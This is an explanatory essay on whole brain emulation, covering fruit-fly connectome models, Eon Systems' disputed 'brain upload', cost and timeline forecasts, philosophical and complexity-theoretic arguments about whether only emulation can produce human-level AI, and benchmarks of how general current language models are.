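In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known whole-brain model of the fruit fly. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level when nothing happens. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and the neuron fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w_ij = g × A_ij

where A_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other neurons. The constant g is the same throughout the brain, and the team found it by trial and error. All neurons also share the same threshold and other settings.

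Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above the resting level and each synapse contributes 0.25 millivolts. If j has 20 synapses onto i, each spike in j raises i's voltage by 5 millivolts. One spike is not enough to make i fire, but two in quick succession are, unless an inhibitory neuron pushes the voltage back down.

When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread and set off the feeding response. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced grooming. Nobody had trained the model to feed, so this is good evidence that the wiring alone determines a lot of simple behaviour. But the team silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not learn, court or fly.

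Much larger models exist, but they are based on much less data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips commonly used for AI. The model took ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and such scans are far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. A supercomputer can therefore simulate as many simple neurons as a human brain has, but there is no reason to expect a network with guessed wiring to think like a person.

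The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a supercomputer model of the mouse cortex for virtual experiments. According to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*, the model covers the whole cortex in realistic biophysical detail, and researchers can use it to watch how damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads. Only a tiny part of the mouse cortex has been mapped down to its synapses, so the modellers must have inferred most of the wiring. The model can still be useful for studying disease, but it is not an emulation of any particular mouse's brain.

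The main difficulty with hardware is moving and storing data. In the Fudan run, GPUs spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another. A mouse model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but a leading chip such as the Blackwell Ultra holds only 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to eight of them just to store the model.

Schons estimates that emulating a human brain would take 20,000 GPUs and about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, assuming better hardware than Fudan had. At that rate, a year of emulated life would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Large AI companies could afford that much computing, so a lack of experimental data is the bigger obstacle.

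### Eon Systems and the virtual fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and starts to eat. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented it as the first "multi-behavior brain upload". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling it "a real uploaded animal". The posts drew millions of views. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

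On 10 March the company published a more modest technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined Shiu's brain model to a published model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program went through a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
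2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire in response.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to imitate how real flies walk, so the brain model influenced when and where the simulated fly walked, but not how it moved its legs. Eon compared its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body, but the program used only a handful, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affected the simulated fly's movements. Eon called the visual system's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had so little influence on behaviour.

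In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation objected that the body model could hide failures of the brain model. If the controllers turn almost any signal into a proper step, a viewer cannot tell a good brain model from random noise. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, worried that exaggerated claims would damage the field's credibility. Eon had published no scientific paper on the virtual fly. According to The Decoder, it had released code only for the brain model, which was based on Shiu's 2024 paper, and not for the link to the body.

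### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the announcement, a group at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. They connected the body's 148 sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding movements that matched those of real flies.

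The result walked much like a fly, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than a worm has in total. The trained network produced the walking, and the worm's wiring only supplied it with varied signals. Realistic behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a model's brain is realistic.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. He said the company partly wanted to show that such work was exciting and no longer science fiction.

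It is less clear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon says it used slightly modified controllers that had learned by imitation, and set their links to the brain by hand. In either case, the walking came largely from training, so the objection applies to it. The objection is weaker for the grooming, because the signal from the dusty antennae had to travel through the fly's wiring to the right command neurons, and random wiring would probably not have delivered it. But Shiu's model had already reproduced grooming in 2024, without a body.

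### Controls and internal activity

The obvious control is to scramble the connectome, keep everything else the same and see which behaviours remain. If the fly still walks to its food, the real wiring was not responsible for that behaviour. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. Brunton and colleagues likewise argued in *The digital sphinx* that a random network would have worked equally well in their sphinx, but they didn't test it, and a reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring may have contributed something, since worms also move rhythmically.

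The same control would help in assessing the videos enthusiasts made after the release of the male fly connectome in September 2026. These showed the fly's brain playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom, and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault found that most of the projects with public code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had learned a single track and could not play others. Some projects placed a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, as the sphinx did.

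If scrambling a model's wiring makes it fail, the model has passed only the first test, because many wrong models would also depend on their wiring. Carboncopies argues that an emulation must also match the real brain's internal activity. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. A good model should show the same movement whether or not the task requires a compass. Experimenters can also silence the same neurons in the model and in a living fly, and check whether both change in the same way.

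### Learning and memory

Eon acknowledged that its simulated fly largely lacked learning, plasticity, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. Real flies react differently to sugar when they are hungry, and they can learn to avoid a smell.

For human-level AI, this gap is more serious than crude leg movements, because people usually handle unfamiliar tasks by learning. A model of a human brain with fixed connections might recall its past but could not form lasting new memories in the usual way. To emulate learning, modellers need to know the rules by which synapses change, but a connectome records only the state of the synapses at death. It also matters whose brain researchers scan. Carboncopies argues that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths is generic and should not be called an upload.

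Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study that combined the wiring of a brain region in the elephantnose fish with other data. They say the result is the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But the model covers only that region, which specialises in processing signals. Mineault notes that wiring differs little from one fly's brain to another's and drives the brain's function, whereas learning determines much more of what the mammalian cortex does. A method that works for flies may therefore fail for mice.

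### When a human emulation might arrive

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour proved detailed enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. More recent forecasts vary widely:

| Forecast | Fly or zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
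| Schons (2026) | 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Allen Institute (May 2026) | 2029–2034 | No date | A few decades away |
| Eon Systems and Wissner-Gross (March 2026) | Announced as achieved | By 2028 | 2031–2036 |

The dates for Eon come from its plan for the mouse and the forecast in TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) that people will be able to move their minds to computers in five to ten years. The company was raising money at the time, and its fly upload does not support such a short schedule. Schons's forecast and the one in Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both draw on the 2025 report, which an Allen Institute scientist helped write, so the two are not independent.

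Schons's dates depend on first building a convincing model of a small brain, which he thinks would take an investment of about $100 million. Emulating a mouse brain would then cost about $1 billion, and a human brain tens of billions. He allows that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and cost ten times as much, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, putting it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His budget also assumes that mapping keeps getting cheaper, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion if the expected cost for a mouse were scaled up.

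An emulation needs every step to work, so it is less likely to succeed by a given date than any single step. Suppose mapping a human brain, predicting its activity from its structure and modelling its plasticity each have a 70% chance of being possible by 2050. If the three are independent, the chance that all will be possible by then is about 34%. Progress in one could help the others, which would raise that figure.

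AI could bring the date forward, and AI software has already removed much of the work of tracing neurons. Schons doubts that such gains will speed up the whole project as much, because people must still prepare and handle tissue, and chemical processes take time. The limit in the speed-up formula for AI research applies here too. If laboratory work that AI cannot speed up took a quarter of the time, the project could go at most four times as fast. AI might also find methods that need less laboratory work, which would raise the limit.

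Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any one person's memories or personality. Such a model would not be a whole brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, which requires a copy of a particular brain, but it could still be a general AI. One risk of combining data is that averaging can produce an effect found in none of the brains. Suppose the effect of one neuron on another is the strength of their synapse times the sensitivity of the receiving neuron. If one animal has a strength of 2 and a sensitivity of 8, and another has 8 and 2, the effect is 16 in both. A model that averages the two animals has a strength and sensitivity of 5, so the effect is 25.

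## Arguments that only emulation can reach human-level AI

Supporters of whole brain emulation often conflate three claims: that a human brain can be emulated, that an emulation will be the first human-level AI, and that no other method can produce one. Someone could accept the first claim but expect other kinds of AI to arrive long before emulation. Someone could also accept the second but think that other methods would have succeeded eventually. Only the third claim would make emulation necessary, and the arguments for it are the weakest.

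### Whether emulation is possible

Besides his argument from evolution, Chalmers gave an argument from emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore human-level AI will arrive before long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. He defended the second step by arguing that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy. The third step is almost true by definition, since a successful emulation behaves roughly as the person would.

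Critics have disputed each step of the argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any computer program can do. Penrose attributed this to quantum processes in the brain, and Chalmers replied that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside because he measured intelligence by behaviour alone. He gave more weight to the possibility that something non-physical affects what the brain does. He thought the evidence was against it but did not consider the matter settled.

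None of these objections supports the view that only emulation can work. If the brain relies on something that no computer can reproduce, a scanned brain running on a computer will fail along with every other program.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, objected that people can emulate only systems that people designed, because any model of a natural system simplifies it. In a model of a whole brain, the small errors would compound, as they do in long-range weather forecasts. This is a good reason to doubt that an emulation could predict what a particular person will say next month. But a weather model that puts next month's storms in the wrong places still produces realistic storms, and an emulation could likewise keep thinking competently after its thoughts diverged from the original's. The errors would matter more if they pushed the model into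 something like a seizure, and nobody can rule that out yet. Even Sandberg (2014), who helped write the standard roadmap, called emulation far beyond current capabilities and possibly infeasible even in theory.

If Chalmers's emulation argument succeeds, it counts slightly against the claim that only emulation can work. A working emulation would show that a computer program can have human-level intelligence. Search and training are ways of finding programs, and though they might never find one that good, anyone who predicts this needs a reason, which the emulation argument does not provide. Chalmers wrote that his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". He doubted that programmers would write a general AI directly, but he did not rule out machine learning or artificial evolution.

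He also pointed out that a more accurate emulation of a brain is only a more accurate copy, whereas engineers can usually make a system more capable by improving its learning algorithm. Getting beyond human level would take another method, although emulated researchers running on fast hardware might help find it.

### Hanson's case that emulation will come first

Hanson based his forecast on how slowly AI seemed to be moving. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he looked back over 20 years of work on reasoning with probabilities, the area he knew best, and guessed that it had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability. He noticed no acceleration, and thought progress might even have slowed over 30 years.

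He then put the same question to other researchers about their own subfields. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, they generally answered less than 10%, and only one, in the slowest-moving subfield, saw any acceleration. If 20 years of work covers 5% to 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years at that rate. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably need longer.

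Hanson thought emulation needs only finer scanning, better models of brain cells and more computing power. All three already exist in some form, so he expected steady improvement to make emulation feasible sooner.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to the assumption that progress does not accelerate. The table shows the years still to go after the first 20 if the pace stays constant or keeps doubling:

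| Share of the distance covered in the first 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Pace doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 77 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 57 | 23 |

The sample was also small, at about 15 experts according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. Extrapolating from their answers gives 372 years, but the same method applied to a later and larger survey gives 36. Human-level AI may also require progress in only some subfields, or it may require subfields that do not exist yet.

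Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that AI researchers seemed to contradict themselves. When asked for a date in surveys, they expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, but when Hanson asked about progress, their answers implied centuries. One of her explanations was that Hanson's few respondents happened to work in slow subfields or were hard to impress.

It is also unclear what a percentage of the distance to human level means, because it depends on the choice of scale. Brain mapping shows how much this choice matters, even though researchers there can at least count neurons. In the 40 years from the worm's connectome to the male fruit fly's, the largest complete map grew from 302 neurons to about 166,000. A human brain has 86 billion. The fly's map is 0.0002% of the way there by number of neurons, and adding neurons at a constant rate would take about 20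 million more years. If progress is measured in tenfold increases instead, researchers have covered 32% of the distance between worm and human, and the rest would take about 83 years at the same rate of increase. Hanson's respondents had to choose a scale like one of these for abilities, which are much harder to count than neurons.

### The 2008 debate and what followed

Hanson defended his view against Yudkowsky in an online debate in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They argued mainly about whether a general AI could improve itself very quickly, but their disagreement also affects estimates of how long it should take to build AI without emulation.

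Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. Yet the team did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. If intelligence also needs many small insights, building it piece by piece will be slow. Copying a brain would then be attractive because evolution has already accumulated those insights.

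Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had lacked a strong enough feedback loop. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work, and on how much early gains help produce later ones. He thought these factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. In two guest posts, Shulman discussed what would happen once emulations existed, including whether they could themselves cause a sudden jump in capability. A fast takeoff is therefore compatible with emulations arriving first.

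Neither side could prove in 2008 which technology would arrive first, but progress since then has favoured AI built without emulation. Hanson's method estimated progress in each subfield of AI separately, whereas large language models have advanced many subfields at once. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, told him that her field had come 5% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. Researchers in that field used puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?", which language models now solve routinely. This fits poorly with a forecast of centuries, although solving such puzzles does not amount to human-level analogy.

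Emulation has advanced too, but researchers still have no faithful model of a fly, and the more careful forecasts put a human emulation decades away. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Hanson guesses emulation will be available within a century and that Sandberg's median date is 2064. It adds that researchers tend to expect the first general AI to come from another route. Hanson's guess allows emulation to arrive first only if his forecast for other AI is roughly right. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* criticises him for doing too little to show that emulation is plausible.

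### What AI researchers expected

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of approaches from a list, and they chose between four and five on average. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 29.0% of respondents, the same share as evolutionary algorithms. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%, and 39.6% chose artificial neural networks.

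Of the people who had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford, 46% chose emulation, compared with none of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

| Group | Answered | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 88 |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 111 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 250 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 100 |

These figures imply that about 33 of the roughly 49 people who chose emulation came from the general AI conferences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap, so this group was probably unusually familiar with the idea. None of the most-cited authors chose emulation, but this result is not decisive because only 29 of them answered. If 10% of such authors favoured emulation, a sample of 29 would still include no supporters about 5% of the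 time.

The survey is weak evidence about which technology will come first, and it does not test whether emulation is the only way. Most people who chose emulation must also have chosen other approaches, given how many the average respondent ticked. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a great deal. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, 41% of respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

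### Emulation as a hedge

A person can support work on emulation without expecting it to reach general AI first. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene (2024) started from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. He expected growth to slow sharply after that, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending once a computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion. If general AI did not arrive within about a decade, it might therefore be a long way off.

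Koene considered what would happen if larger models became so expensive that hiring human researchers made more sense, and human-level AI had still not arrived. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which might have to come from studying the brain. He argued for studying whole brains because the important ideas may lie in how different parts work together. The hippocampus, for example, can store a new episode after a single experience, but a person needs other regions to make use of it. He wanted models built from scans of particular brains, so that researchers could follow one thought through the actual circuits instead of relying on correlations.

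This is a sensible argument for spending some money on emulation, but it only applies if scaling stalls. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before, which is evidence that no stall had begun, though Koene's scenario concerns the end of the decade. The benefits of emulation research would also come slowly. If full emulation arrives in the late 2040s at the earliest, most of the research's value before then would come from what researchers learn from partial models.

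Others now promote emulation for its possible safety. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) explains that faster progress in AI made it timely to revisit emulation, which might produce software that shares human values because it is based on human brains. People who give this reason usually worry that another kind of AI will come first, so they presumably think other kinds are possible.

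### The argument from complexity

The book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, contains an explicit claim that nothing but emulation could work. Landgrebe and Smith use it to argue that general AI is impossible. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which comes to this:

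1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. It is mathematically impossible to predict complex systems in this way.
5. Therefore general AI is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Some systems are ergodic, which means that averages over time and space describe them well. A gambler who knows the average of many throws of a die, for instance, knows all there is to know about the next throw. Complex systems are not ergodic, and their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. In a conversation, for example, an average over all conversations is little help in predicting this one, and a remark from an hour ago can change what a sentence means now. Landgrebe and Smith infer that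 nobody can collect adequate data for training a machine to converse, because there is no stable distribution to sample from.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that the fourth step confuses what is impossible with known mathematics with what is impossible with any mathematics. Known mathematics may be unable to model a complex system fully. But to show that no mathematics ever could, Landgrebe and Smith would need a proof, like Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Instead, they explain why each existing method falls short. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of models, but say that a sufficiently large advance is impossible, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, yet it was later invented.

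Rapaport also denies that general AI needs a perfect model. People drive cars, follow conversations and respond to emergencies with a very incomplete picture of the world, and they make mistakes. A self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if nobody could prove it safe. Any model has to leave things out, because a mind that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He thinks imperfection may be what makes general AI possible.

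Finally, Rapaport rejects the claim that people must emulate the brain to build a general AI. AI researchers want to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out, and copying a brain is one possible way to do that. Human abilities vary widely, so a general AI needs only to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith say they reject other strategies later in their book, but he thinks they have assumed that intelligence and the brain's workings are the same thing, when AI research is partly trying to discover whether they are.

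Rapaport is right about the missing proof, and the book's own examples support him. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers among the systems that mathematics cannot fully analyse, yet engineers build both. Training weakens their case further. Engineers adjust a network until its answers are good enough, without writing down a model that predicts conversation, and language models now hold long conversations on most subjects. The models make mistakes, as Landgrebe and Smith predicted, but their conversations go much further than they thought possible. Rapaport still thinks that language models lack real understanding and that a general AI will need to combine them with other methods.

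### The argument that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more mathematical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program like a human mind could exist in principle, but they argue that finding it from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who receives perfect records of situations and of how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented, to find a program that behaves like people. The program has to meet only a very low standard. Let B be the set of possible behaviours, and let B_s be the ones that people might show in situation s. For a program A, the requirement is

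Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n measures how complex the situations are. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 in each situation. Random guessing then looks human 1% of the time, and the program must do slightly better. The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With ε = 1/n² and n = 100, for example, 1.01% is enough. Dr. Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time.

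To show that no efficient method can do this reliably, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle that is already known to be intractable. The puzzle supplies strings of bits, each with a one-bit answer, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The proof goes as follows:

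1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Give it examples from the puzzle as if they were records of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat this enough times to rule out luck.
4. If the best program beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which nobody can do, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist. They infer that present AI systems are "decoys", which look human in casual use but are wrong in a vast number of situations. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable.

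In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, and examples from the puzzle may look nothing like it, so the method could learn human behaviour well and fail on the puzzle. The proof rules out a method that can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists already knew to be impossible.

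Guerzhoy argues that the proof must contain an error by applying it to a different task. If "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet" replaces "human behaviour", every step still holds, so the proof would show that no program can learn to label those photographs, although programs learned to do so years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

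Human behaviour has much structure that a learning method can exploit. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and natural images have regular patterns. Some behaviour cannot be learned from records, such as the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key missing from the records. But a general AI does not need to predict those messages any more than another person does.

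Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that general AI is learnable. A proof either way would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has produced, and would have to consider learning methods particularly suited to that behaviour. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues therefore gives little reason to expect training to fail, and the unhuman mistakes they observe in current systems need a separate explanation. The theorem also concerns resemblance to people, whereas a general AI only has to match what people can do. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played Go better than any human and in a different way.

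### Whether either argument would spare emulation

To support the claim that only emulation can work, an argument has to rule out search and training without also ruling out emulation. The complexity argument doesn't do this. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model the brain well enough to emulate it, so if they are right, emulation is the method their argument rules out most directly. A supporter of emulation could accept Landgrebe and Smith's opening claim and reject the rest of their argument, but could then no longer cite the difficulty of modelling complex systems as a reason to think that other methods will fail.

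The intractability argument looks more promising for emulation because it concerns learning from records of behaviour. A brain scan captures the parts that produce the behaviour, so someone with a complete and readable scan would not have to guess the program from its outputs. If the theorem were sound, it might still not apply to emulation.

However, some other methods could escape the proof in the same way. A program that learns by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, does not depend on records of human behaviour either. Current plans for emulation also include a large learning problem, since researchers hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its activity. If that relationship could be as arbitrary as the puzzle in the proof, they could not learn it efficiently. The researchers expect to succeed because biology is regular, which is essentially Guerzhoy's reason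 for thinking that human behaviour may be learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues do not present emulation as an exception, since they conclude that people cannot feasibly remake minds in computers at all.

A better argument for needing emulation would be that the last step to human intelligence may have depended on an accident so rare that no search will ever repeat it. A brain scan would copy the accident's result, so copying might succeed where search fails. The evidence from evolution cannot rule out such an accident.

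Even so, the argument is weaker against training than against search. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains the accident produced, so some of the benefit may pass to the models through that text. Only the performance of trained systems can show how much.

### Brain-inspired AI

Emulation research may also produce general AI before it produces an emulation. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any individual brain, and has already had successes. The designers of convolutional networks took the basic pattern from the visual cortex, where some cells respond to simple features and others combine the results, and they didn't need to emulate a visual cortex first. Guerzhoy credits this kind of built-in structure for the early success on ImageNet.

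In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 42.0% of respondents chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, and 29.0% chose whole brain emulation. There is reason to expect the first approach to produce general AI sooner, because engineers can use whichever brain mechanisms help, while an emulation has to get every essential one right. As an invented example, suppose that the brain relies on ten important mechanisms, and that researchers have an independent 50% chance of working out each one by some date. The chance that they have all ten by then is about 0.1%. If engineers could build a general AI from any four of them, combined with existing methods, the chance that they have enough is about 83%.

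Emulation copies mechanisms without explaining them, so if scanning improves much faster than neuroscience, a scanned brain could run before anyone had learned much from it. But researchers will probably have working models of a fly or a mouse long before a human one, and such models are much easier to study than living brains. An experimenter can stop the model at any moment, switch off any neuron and run the same second again. Chalmers likewise expected brain simulations to add greatly to what people understand about thinking, and engineers could use what they learned before a complete human emulation existed.

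A general AI of this kind would not rule out the weaker claim that people could not have built it without learning from the brain. The line between such an AI and an emulation could also blur if the first models of a human brain combine data from many people, as Schons expects.

Research meant to produce a faithful copy of a human mind could give engineers enough ideas to build something that works like a brain in some respects but has no particular person's values. This possibility complicates the safety case for emulation. Bostrom has argued that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of the three routes, and Eth explains that it would be messier than AI built from the ground up.

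## How general AI built without emulation has become

Language models are the main evidence on both claims, but what they show depends on how general they are. If they match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, general AI already exists and was built without emulating a brain. If they are narrow, a narrow system is already doing part of AI research. Researchers have tried to assess how general they are by testing separate mental abilities, by measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, and by giving it paid work, and the answers differ a good deal.

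### A profile of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define general AI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of research on ability tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. They adapted the human tests for AI and gave ten abilities equal weight, so that a total of 100% means general AI:

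| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
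| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for long-term memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from recent experience, as a new colleague usually does after being corrected twice. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so it forgets a correction when the conversation ends unless other software saves a note.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the much stronger models of late 2026 have no official total.

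The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting makes memory too easy to do without. A system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore uses a family of averages that penalise uneven profiles to different degrees:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

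Here each s is the share of the available marks for one ability. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero makes the total zero. A total of zero seems too harsh, since people with severe amnesia can still reason and converse well, though most of them could not learn a new profession.

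*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead compares a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total score. A system could score above the median person on all ten, or far above the median on nine and below it on one.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems that researchers tested in 2025 do not meet the standard of the well-educated adult, because it requires parity on every ability. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

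### Learning an unfamiliar game

A test of existing skills may not measure the ability to acquire new ones. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs a series of tests based on this idea. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

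ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Unlike a record of wins, the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software called the Provider Adapter. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. The adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

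TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard set-up. On that set-up, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large gain in a few months.

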